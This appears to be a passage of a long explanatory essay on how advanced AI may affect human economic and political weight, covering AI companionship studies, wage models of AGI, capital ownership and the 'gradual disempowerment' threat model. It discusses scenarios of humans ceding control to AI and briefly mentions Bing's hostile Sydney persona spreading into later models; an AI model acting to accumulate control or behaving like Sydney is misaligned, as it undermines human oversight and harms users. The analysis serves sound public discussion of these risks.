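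A better experiment would vary how the machine succeeds. Researchers could ask people how much understanding it takes to write a good eulogy, show them excellent ones written by a program, and then ask again. Half would read that the program stitches together phrases from old eulogies, and the other half that it works out what each family needs to hear. If people are learning from what the program can do, the first group should lower its estimate and the second should hardly change. If they are protecting their pride, both groups should lower their estimates, perhaps the second group more, because its program is a closer rival to humans. Researchers could also have some participants write beforehand about a value that matters to them, which has made people less defensive about unwelcome facts in other experiments. If those participants lowered their estimates less, pride would be part of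 the cause.

Machines' failures offer another test of whether people are defending a special place for humans. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers found it much harder to make robots walk or clear a table than to make programs play chess. Someone who learns from machines should conclude that walking takes more intelligence than it seemed to, but someone who wants humans to be special would have little reason to, since dogs also walk.

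### Comfort from people and from AI

The experiments with labels give some support to Altman's claim that people care most about other people. Because the work is the same under both labels, the experiments show that people prefer the human version when all else is equal, but they don't measure how much quality people would give up to get it.

A preference for human art is also of little use to painters if buyers can't tell which works are human-made or can't trust the labels. *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees et al., 2023) paired fifty human artworks with images that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 produced in the same styles. Participants who didn't know where the pictures came from preferred the AI ones.

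The same problem arises in friendship. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that participants felt closer to AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

People who seek comfort also care about its source. Rubin and colleagues published nine studies with 6,282 participants in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Participants received sympathetic replies about their own emotional situations. AI had written all the replies, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over AI. Zhao (2025) set out to repeat the first study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*

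AI does much better when people compare its replies with what humans actually write. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from Reddit and compared doctors' answers there with ChatGPT's. Health professionals who did not know which was which preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote short answers in their spare time, so the study does not show how ChatGPT compares with a good consultation. But in 2025 Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues reported that people also found AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, and still did when they knew who had written each one.

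These findings are compatible. Rubin and colleagues kept the words the same, so only the label could make a difference. Ovsyannikova's group let AI and humans write their own replies, and the AI replies were enough better to outweigh the label's effect. Her participants were also judging replies to other people's troubles. A person whose mother has just died may care more about who is writing than an onlooker grading the text does.

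Many people use AI for company. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion, and about a third of those who used one found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. But 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with AI companions. Companionship is also a small part of what people do with general chatbots. OpenAI and the economist David Deming found in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of these users become very attached. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. In response, the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

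This attachment does not seem to require a belief that AI has feelings. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, and on average they rated ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock. People who use AI companions may think AI feels more than the average person does. They may also value being listened to at three in the morning, when no friend is awake, regardless of what is listening. A person can sincerely prefer human company and still spend most evenings with AI, because seeing people takes planning and they may say no.

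Some of the people most involved with AI also worry about humanity's place. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of intimacy with conversational AI, quotes a participant who asked whether many people will "only end up working for AI" once its emotional abilities surpass those of most humans. Other participants feared that people would choose AI partners because AI is more convenient and always available.

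An AI companion is also convenient because it has no life of its own to talk about. A friend or a spouse expects some conversations to be about them, but every conversation with an AI companion can be about the user. The user might feel more central than ever while mattering to fewer people.

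## Can people keep economic weight if machines do most of the work?

A preference for human art or human company provides income only if somebody pays for that art or company. If machines did most of the work, people could sell whatever labour others still wanted or live on the income from machines they owned. Economists disagree about how much either would bring in and how much say it would give people over the economy.

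### Comparative advantage and wages

Economists who doubt that machines will leave people with nothing to do often appeal to comparative advantage. The English economist David Ricardo explained the idea in 1817 with an example about wine and cloth. England needed 100 workers for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal was better at both, needing only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Both countries still gained if England traded that amount of cloth for that amount of Portuguese wine. Portugal got its cloth with the work of 80 people instead of 90, and England got its wine with the work of 100 instead of 120. Each country had a comparative advantage in the product it could make by giving up less of the other product than its trading partner would.

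The reasoning also applies to a person and a machine that is better at everything. Unless the machine is better by the same ratio at every task, the two produce more by dividing the work. But we can't tell from this how well the weaker partner will live. In Ricardo's example, 100 English workers earn as much as 80 Portuguese workers, so an English worker earns 80% as much as a Portuguese worker. If England had needed 10,000 workers for the cloth and 12,000 for the wine, trade would still have helped both countries, but an English worker would have earned less than 1% of what a Portuguese worker did, which might not be enough to live on.

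*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, applies the idea of comparative advantage to a farm. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up five ton-miles of hauling to plough an acre, while the tractor gives up ten. A farmer with three acres to plough should therefore give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if the extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

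### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people's role as the most important factor in production would shrink, just as the role of farm horses shrank until tractors replaced them all.

Horses had done well for a long time before that. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. In England, the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell to one within three years of the railway's arrival. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

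By 1960 the United States had only three million horses, because engines had become good enough to replace them in almost everything. Yet an observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that new machines always create more work for horses. The change was slow enough to be misleading, since in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noticed that farm statistics made horses look more productive just as they were becoming less worth keeping. If harvests stay the same and farmers keep fewer horses each year, the harvest per horse goes up. Output per worker could likewise rise in a trade that is about to disappear.

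In 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, Leontief worried that unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, but it has mostly been far lower since. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) lists this concern among those that look mistaken in hindsight. The computers of his time affected people much as railways had affected horses, by taking over some tasks and creating others. His comparison of workers to horses becomes relevant again if AI can do nearly everything people do, as engines eventually could do nearly everything horses did.

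People also have advantages that horses lacked. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own machines, vote and revolt, and that they often want other people to serve them. The horse population shrank because farmers bred fewer horses as the work declined, whereas people would still be there and need to eat.

### What a worker would earn once AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, works out what would happen to wages in an extreme case where AGI can do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. The supply is still finite at any given moment, and a computer doing one job cannot do another at the same time. It may therefore make sense to leave some jobs to people even though machines could do them.

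Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, keeps growing too. His likely examples include producing energy, growing food, scientific research and national defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Here he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. The examples are guesses, since the division depends on what people will want in future.

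In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Comparative advantage would not reserve any of this work for people alone. If only people produced energy, for example, the supply would stay the same because the number of people is fixed, while machines did more and more of everything else. Energy would become so valuable that somebody would use computers to produce it.

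People may keep doing some supplementary work. Restrepo's reason, as Fortune (2026) summarized it, is that much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

A person's wage then depends on what it would cost to replace them. Suppose a computer could do an hour of an accountant's work with $30 worth of computing. No employer would pay her more than $30 an hour, but competition between employers would push her wage up to about that much, because hiring her frees $30 worth of computing for other uses. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated would earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise somebody would automate those jobs.

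This gives a simple formula for the labour share, the part of an economy's income that pays for human work. H is the amount of computing that could replace all human work, and C is the amount that machines supply. If each unit of computing earns the same whether a person or a machine supplies it, the labour share is H/(H + C). The table assumes H is 100 and each unit earns $1.

| Machine computing (C) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
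|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Total wages do not fall in any row. The labour share falls because output grows while wages do not. Restrepo derives the same formula, which is exact if all work is a bottleneck. If some people do supplementary work for less than it would cost to replace them, the formula gives an upper limit on the labour share.

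Restrepo estimates how far labour's share of income could fall by comparing brains with computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, and that they might one day perform 10^54. On these figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. Computing capacity would have to double about sixteen times to match the lower estimate for brains, and then about seven more times to bring the labour share down to 1%. The share could fall that far much sooner, because H measures the computing needed to do people's work, which may be far less than a brain uses, just as a pocket calculator needs almost none to do arithmetic.

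Restrepo concludes that people will no longer be needed to raise living standards. If half of all people stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### When wages could fall

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group cannot earn less after AGI than they did before it. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, they would produce at least what they used to earn. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy could produce more by moving them there. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old wages.

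The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies could outbid them for both. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help produce more energy and make more land usable.

In a reply to readers, the LessWrong author who wrote about horses describes a similar danger with equipment, using a hypothetical economy where investors can either buy tools for workers or pay for fully automated production. If labour would normally receive two-thirds of the income from work done with these tools, wages hold steady only if the tools improve at least a third as fast as the robots. With robots improving by 10% a year, the tools would have to improve by about 3.3%. If they improved by only 1% or 2%, investors would gradually stop equipping workers and wages would fall. *Economic Policy Challenges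 for the Age of AI* (2024) also predicts that wages will fall as machines that can perfectly replace workers become more common.

Wages could instead rise if AI makes scientific discoveries. Restrepo's equations imply that the better technology would make an hour of human work more valuable too, so wages would grow, though more slowly than output.

Even if total wages rise, individual workers may lose. Restrepo describes two ways the economy could reach AGI. If computing power is scarce, workers move to other tasks as companies gradually automate. If computing power is plentiful, companies automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. People who can do an essential task that AI cannot do yet would earn a large premium, as Lancashire's weavers did before the power loom. Once AI could do the last task that used their skill, their pay would drop suddenly.

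Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also find that automation can raise wages at first and lower them later. In their model, wages stay high as long as labour is scarce compared with machines. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages could stay high indefinitely. If the brain's limits cap that complexity, machines reach the cap in a finite time.

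### Early evidence from the labour market

Economists cannot test a theory about AGI on today's labour market, but they can check whether AI has begun to affect jobs. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported on American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs.

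Other studies from 2025 found little or no effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that AI chatbots had hardly any effect on pay or hours. Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

These findings may all be right. Companies can save money by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, and a problem confined to young people in a few occupations would barely affect national figures. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed to the fall in hiring. The Stanford team tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same company, and found that the change affected employment more than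 pay. The handloom weavers, by contrast, kept their work for years while their pay collapsed.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect AI to transform the economy slowly because production depends on many tasks, and one that goes badly can ruin the rest. They call such tasks weak links. A faulty rubber seal, for example, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

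In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at individual tasks in key sectors of the American economy has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep improving quickly. It accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to a summary of their work by Markus' Academy (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026).

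Weak links limit what even a perfect machine can add. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and in Jones and Tonetti's model an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In a factory with 100 steps that each take an hour, output can double if machines do 50 of the steps instantly, rise tenfold if they do 90, and rise a hundredfold if they do 99. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps, so Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

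Forecasters disagree about how long that will take. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that AI would make output only 4% higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by then, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

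Slow growth could be good for workers. If machines made everything else cheap but some essential step still needed people, those people could charge a lot for it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise, though they expect robots to take over that step eventually. Only people who could do the remaining work would get the high pay. If that work were repairing power lines, a laid-off accountant would gain little, and the electricians' high wages would give companies a strong reason to build a robot to do it.

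Labour would permanently keep its importance if there were an essential task that machines could never do at any price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows this by adding physical work of this kind to Restrepo's equations. Restrepo assumes there is no such task, because he defines AGI as able to do everything. It is hard to name an essential task that no machine could ever do, but some essential tasks may remain too expensive to automate for decades.

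*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes checking machines' work as a different bottleneck. In reply to Restrepo, it argues that people "will indeed be missed", because somebody must decide what the machines should do, verify the results and accept liability for mistakes. Human review is already the bottleneck for Anthropic's engineers. But approval fatigue makes people unreliable checkers, and they may remain liable long after they have stopped doing much of the checking.

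### Work that people want from people

People might keep some jobs because customers prefer a person, even if a machine could do the work better. Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold if the difference in quality were large enough. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". Most would not, but few services are a matter of life and death, and diners may not mind a waiter who is slower than a robot.

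Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector: work such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts, where the human being is part of what the customer is buying. He reasons from what happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between industries to people becoming richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

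He also argues that people value things more when others can't have them, and that AI weakens this effect. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy than when there were many copies. For AI-generated art, the difference was 21%, apparently because bidders assumed that a machine could always make another.

Imas's evidence on spending is weaker than it looks. Rich households spend more on restaurants, entertainment and education, but until recently they could only buy these services from people. Their spending shows that they like being served, but not necessarily that they would refuse a good machine. His Starbucks example has the same weakness. The company cut staff and then hired more baristas after deciding that it had automated too much, but the machines may not have been good enough. Imas says only that human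 services will remain a substantial part of the economy, and accepts that labour's overall share of income may fall.

Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, explains how such demand could in theory keep the labour share high. Trammell imagines people who can each get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, however many there are, and at most one from human performances. As machine-made goods become more plentiful, each extra one adds almost no satisfaction, and their prices fall faster than their quantity rises. The number of human performers stays the same. Eventually people spend nearly all their money on performances, even though they get much less satisfaction from them than from machine-made goods.

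Trammell still thinks this is unlikely. Other things may stay scarce, such as land and unspoilt beaches. Governments will want more weapons, and companies more advertising, if their rivals have more. People might also spend almost unlimited amounts on living longer. Many passengers already prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver, and would not switch even if the driver worked for nothing. People also have limited time, so if machines provide much better entertainment, an evening at the theatre will mean giving up something better. In the United States, the arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. A few stars could also take most of the money.

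Suppose people direct half of all spending, and the rest goes on things like data centres and factories. If people spend 40% of their half on services they want a person to provide, and all of that money reaches the people providing them, 20% of output would pay for human work. That would be a large fall, since labour's share of output in rich countries has historically been between 60% and 80%, but it would still leave millions of people with jobs.

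The calculation also shows that people cannot live only by serving one another. They direct 50% of total spending but earn only 20% of the total as wages, so the other 30% has to come from other income. Without it, people would spend 60% of their wages on machine-made goods, and that money would go to the machines' owners. Wages would shrink with each round of spending until almost nothing was left. To keep the musicians and waiters employed, their customers need income from owning machines, or from a government that taxes the owners.

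### Who would own the machines?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, directly or through vehicles such as pension funds. But ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% had no shares in 2022. Poorer households' wealth is mostly in their homes. A modest house plays no part in making computers or robots, so its value might not rise much in an automated economy.

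Until now, wealth accumulation has partly limited itself. When the rich build more factories, each factory becomes less profitable because there are too few workers, and wages rise. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop once robots can replace the workers. The owners' share of income would then approach 100%. The rich would pull further ahead, because they save more of their income and can invest in private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that robots may become easy substitutes for workers, but objects that Trammell and Patel consider only technology and leave out the supply of and demand for capital.

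Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes another possibility, in which the distribution of wealth stops changing. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and nobody can get ahead by working or starting a business.

In both of these futures, humans still own everything. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks AI systems would come to own most of it. He compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocracy, which controlled most wealth and most governments before the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance within about two centuries, in many countries peacefully. The aristocrats owned land, but the biggest profits came from factories and railways. They could not easily buy a share of every new business, because many were small and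 private, and some funded their growth from their own profits. Landlords also could not predict a factory's output as they could a field's, so they could not charge rents high enough to capture the gains.

Millidge argues that humans would lose their share of wealth even if newcomers captured only a little of the new wealth each time the economy grew. How fast this happens depends heavily on how much newcomers capture. Suppose people own everything at first, but their wealth grows by 50% each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, they would be about 58 times as rich but own less than 6% of the total. If their wealth grew by 99% each time, they would still own about 95% after ten doublings, and their share would take nearly 140 doublings to fall to half. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value that new industries create. He also expects people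 to live far better than they do now, even as their share shrinks towards zero.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families who survived and leaves out those who lost their land to revolutions and reforms. A more basic difficulty raised in the discussion is that the law does not currently let AI systems own anything. The wealth the aristocrats lost went to other people, such as mill owners and, to some extent, their workers. Unless AI systems gain property rights or control wealth in someone else's name, new fortunes will belong to human founders and investors. Humans as a whole would then keep their share of wealth, even if most individuals lost theirs.

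Ownership may also bring little control. Millidge notes that shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and that people who own small stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any of them. An investor whose companies were run by AI systems that thought faster than she could would have no more say than the retiree who lives on her shares. Another reader replied that this need not be a problem if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted and were as productive as systems that did not. It would be as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with managers and workers devoted entirely to enriching them. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, and people who own no shares would gain nothing from AI that reliably did what its owners wanted.

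Governments could give those people shares or a regular payment. Alaska puts some of its oil revenue into a fund that pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Voters approved the fund two to one. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would in some ways be easier after full automation, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. They recommend a progressive tax on capital but think countries would have to agree on it, since investors can build their next factory wherever taxes are lowest. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. If one raises its tax, she might put all her new investment into the other. At a return of 5% a year, it would take around a decade before she had twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If robots that build robots raised the return to 100%, it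 would take one year.

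## Could humans lose influence without any machine revolt?

A government could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone a dividend, but people would have that income only while the government kept paying it. Governments answer to their citizens today partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove this need. People could then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

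### From needing people to doing without them

Today's economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, though never all of it, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than deliberate steering does. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society run without human workers.

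People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it. Buyers can pay for it because they earn money from their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy.

If AI does the work better or more cheaply, companies and governments need people less, and people's deliberate attempts to exert influence become weaker too. For example, a strike costs an employer little if machines can take over the next day.

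Competition then puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage, as in Dean Ball's example of a business where people only slow things down. A country that relies on human commanders may likewise fear one that doesn't. This can happen even if nobody wants it. A manager who would rather keep her staff may replace them because she expects to go bankrupt otherwise.

Competition forces people out of their roles only where rivals are free to replace them. American airlines must put two pilots in the cockpit, and none loses business to a domestic rival by doing so because the rule applies to them all. Laws against child labour work the same way. But countries have no common legislature, so a country that wrote such rules for its whole economy could still fall behind the others. Companies may also adopt AI slowly enough for laws to keep up, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued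 in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, people would lose influence as their share of spending fell. If wages shrink as a share of income, households will account for less of all spending unless dividends or government payments make up the difference. Companies would then earn more by selling to other companies' AI systems than to people, and investors would fund chips and power stations rather than houses and restaurants.

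Humans could begin to lose influence before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to be drafting contracts in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning how, and a law firm has little reason to train her. Clients would then have fewer human lawyers to choose from and more reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Songs, recipes and beliefs spread when people copy them, and a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

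Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, from other companies, took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. The example is also weak evidence that culture can do without people, since Sydney spread because people found it fascinating.

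The clearest way for people to lose influence over the state would be for AI to replace soldiers and police. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to do it, and some of them may have relatives there. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been firing on demonstrators changed sides, and the tsar abdicated within days. A ruler with armed drones would not face that risk, and might use AI surveillance to find the organisers before a crowd could gather.

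Paying taxes also gives people influence over the state. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed citizens' money and service in war. But need was never the only reason. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it did not need them for a war.

States regulate companies and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can also spread harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both lawmakers and the public's view of smoking. A company that earns more by replacing people could likewise spend some of the money persuading politicians and voters to let it replace more people.

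Using a healthy institution to repair a failing one can also make the healthy one more fragile. If a state supports citizens who have lost their wages, they come to depend on its payments when it no longer depends on their taxes. They then have to trust that officials will not use those payments against them if they campaign against the government, a risk that workers with private employers do not face.

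### Twice as rich, with a fifth of the say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, and may even become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and people direct all of it through what they buy and the governments they elect. Later it produces 1,000 units, of which people direct 200. If prices have not changed, people are twice as rich, but they direct only a fifth of the economy. AI-run companies direct the other 800 units, which they might spend on computing equipment and electricity for one another.

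Most people would probably notice their extra wealth first, and notice their lost influence when they wanted something that the rest of the economy also wanted. For example, a town might be able to raise twice as much money to protect a valley as it once could, but a company that wants to fill the valley with data centres might be able to offer ten times what the town can now raise.

In the same example, people could face absolute disempowerment if AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If food and housing became five times as expensive, people's 200 units would buy only as much of them as 40 did before. Other things might stay cheap, so a family might be able to afford as many custom-made films as it wanted but not its rent.

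Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and reach more people than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The comparison illustrates the outcome better than how it would come about, since these peoples lost their position through conquest, disease and broken treaties, and could see it happening.

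A loss of influence must also be lasting to count as the catastrophe the paper warns of. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may still have the right to decide, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. In the example above, people who direct a fifth of the economy could regain influence if they could still vote to tax the rest and enforce the tax.

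Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for this, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. That is his personal estimate, and extinction is a far more extreme outcome than anything in the example.

### States that live on oil

No country yet lives on the output of machines, but several get much of their revenue from oil and little from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence of what happens when a state needs its people less. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

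*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), likens the effects of AI to the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse for their ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. It predicts that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off more senior staff, until powerful people and institutions have no reason to invest in anyone else. Drago gives education as an example in a blog post with the same title. A government that earns its money from AI would get no return from preparing people for jobs.

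Not all oil states neglect their people in this way. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and get free schools and health care, and most of those with jobs work for the state. But they could do little when the emir dissolved parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution, which puts them close to relative disempowerment. The people of Equatorial Guinea are closer to absolute disempowerment, since oil made their country one of Africa's richest per person while most of them stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979.

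Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over many decades, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no sign that growing resource income made them more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the foreign companies that had been keeping much of the profit.

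If Ross and Andersen are right, the political effect of AI will depend on who collects the money. A government that owned the data centres, or taxed the few companies that owned them, would resemble an oil state much more than would a government whose AI revenue came from thousands of businesses.

Norway and Botswana are the best-known exceptions to the resource curse. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, saves most of the money in a national fund and usually spends about 3% of the fund's value a year. Botswana has earned much of its public revenue from diamonds, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966. Both countries held competitive elections before the money arrived, which is encouraging for today's democracies. Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil mainly helps authoritarian governments last longer, and the evidence that it destroys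 established democracies is weaker.

A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* thought that comparing Norway with the Congo proves little, because the two countries differ in so many ways that nobody can tell whether good institutions saved Norway. The commenter took the textbook story from a chatbot, but the objection is sound.

Norway also still depends on its citizens, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their wages. Even the Gulf monarchies need workers, although many of them are foreign. An economy in which AI did nearly everything would not need these workers, so neither the oil states nor exceptions like Norway show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody.

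### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He says their account includes only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and omits negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. In his view, this makes society a passive onlooker.

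People act on what they believe is happening, so their beliefs can have real effects even when they are wrong. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their savings. Likewise, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, politicians will come under pressure to restrict it, even if bad management caused the layoffs.

People also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks that many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may organise better than farm labourers could. He imagines them in conflict with a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI. People who form close bonds with AI might also defend it, while others might rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

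Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's worker protections to soften the shock, and China's government to keep tighter control over both AI and what people hear about it. He therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' description of disempowerment as "global and permanent".

Finally, people can react to the prospect of superhuman AI before it arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. It could stop or redirect AI development, in which case expecting superhuman AI would have helped to prevent it.

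Something like this may have begun. In September 2026 David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The following month, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience. News coverage is far from a social singularity, but it shows that people are discussing the danger well before disempowerment is complete.

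Jedlička overstates one point, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. Their defenders can therefore reply that the negative feedback he describes depends on people being needed. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI after a 148-day strike because the studios could not make their shows without them. If the studios had owned a program that wrote equally good scripts, they could have waited much longer. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking certain textile machines punishable by death.

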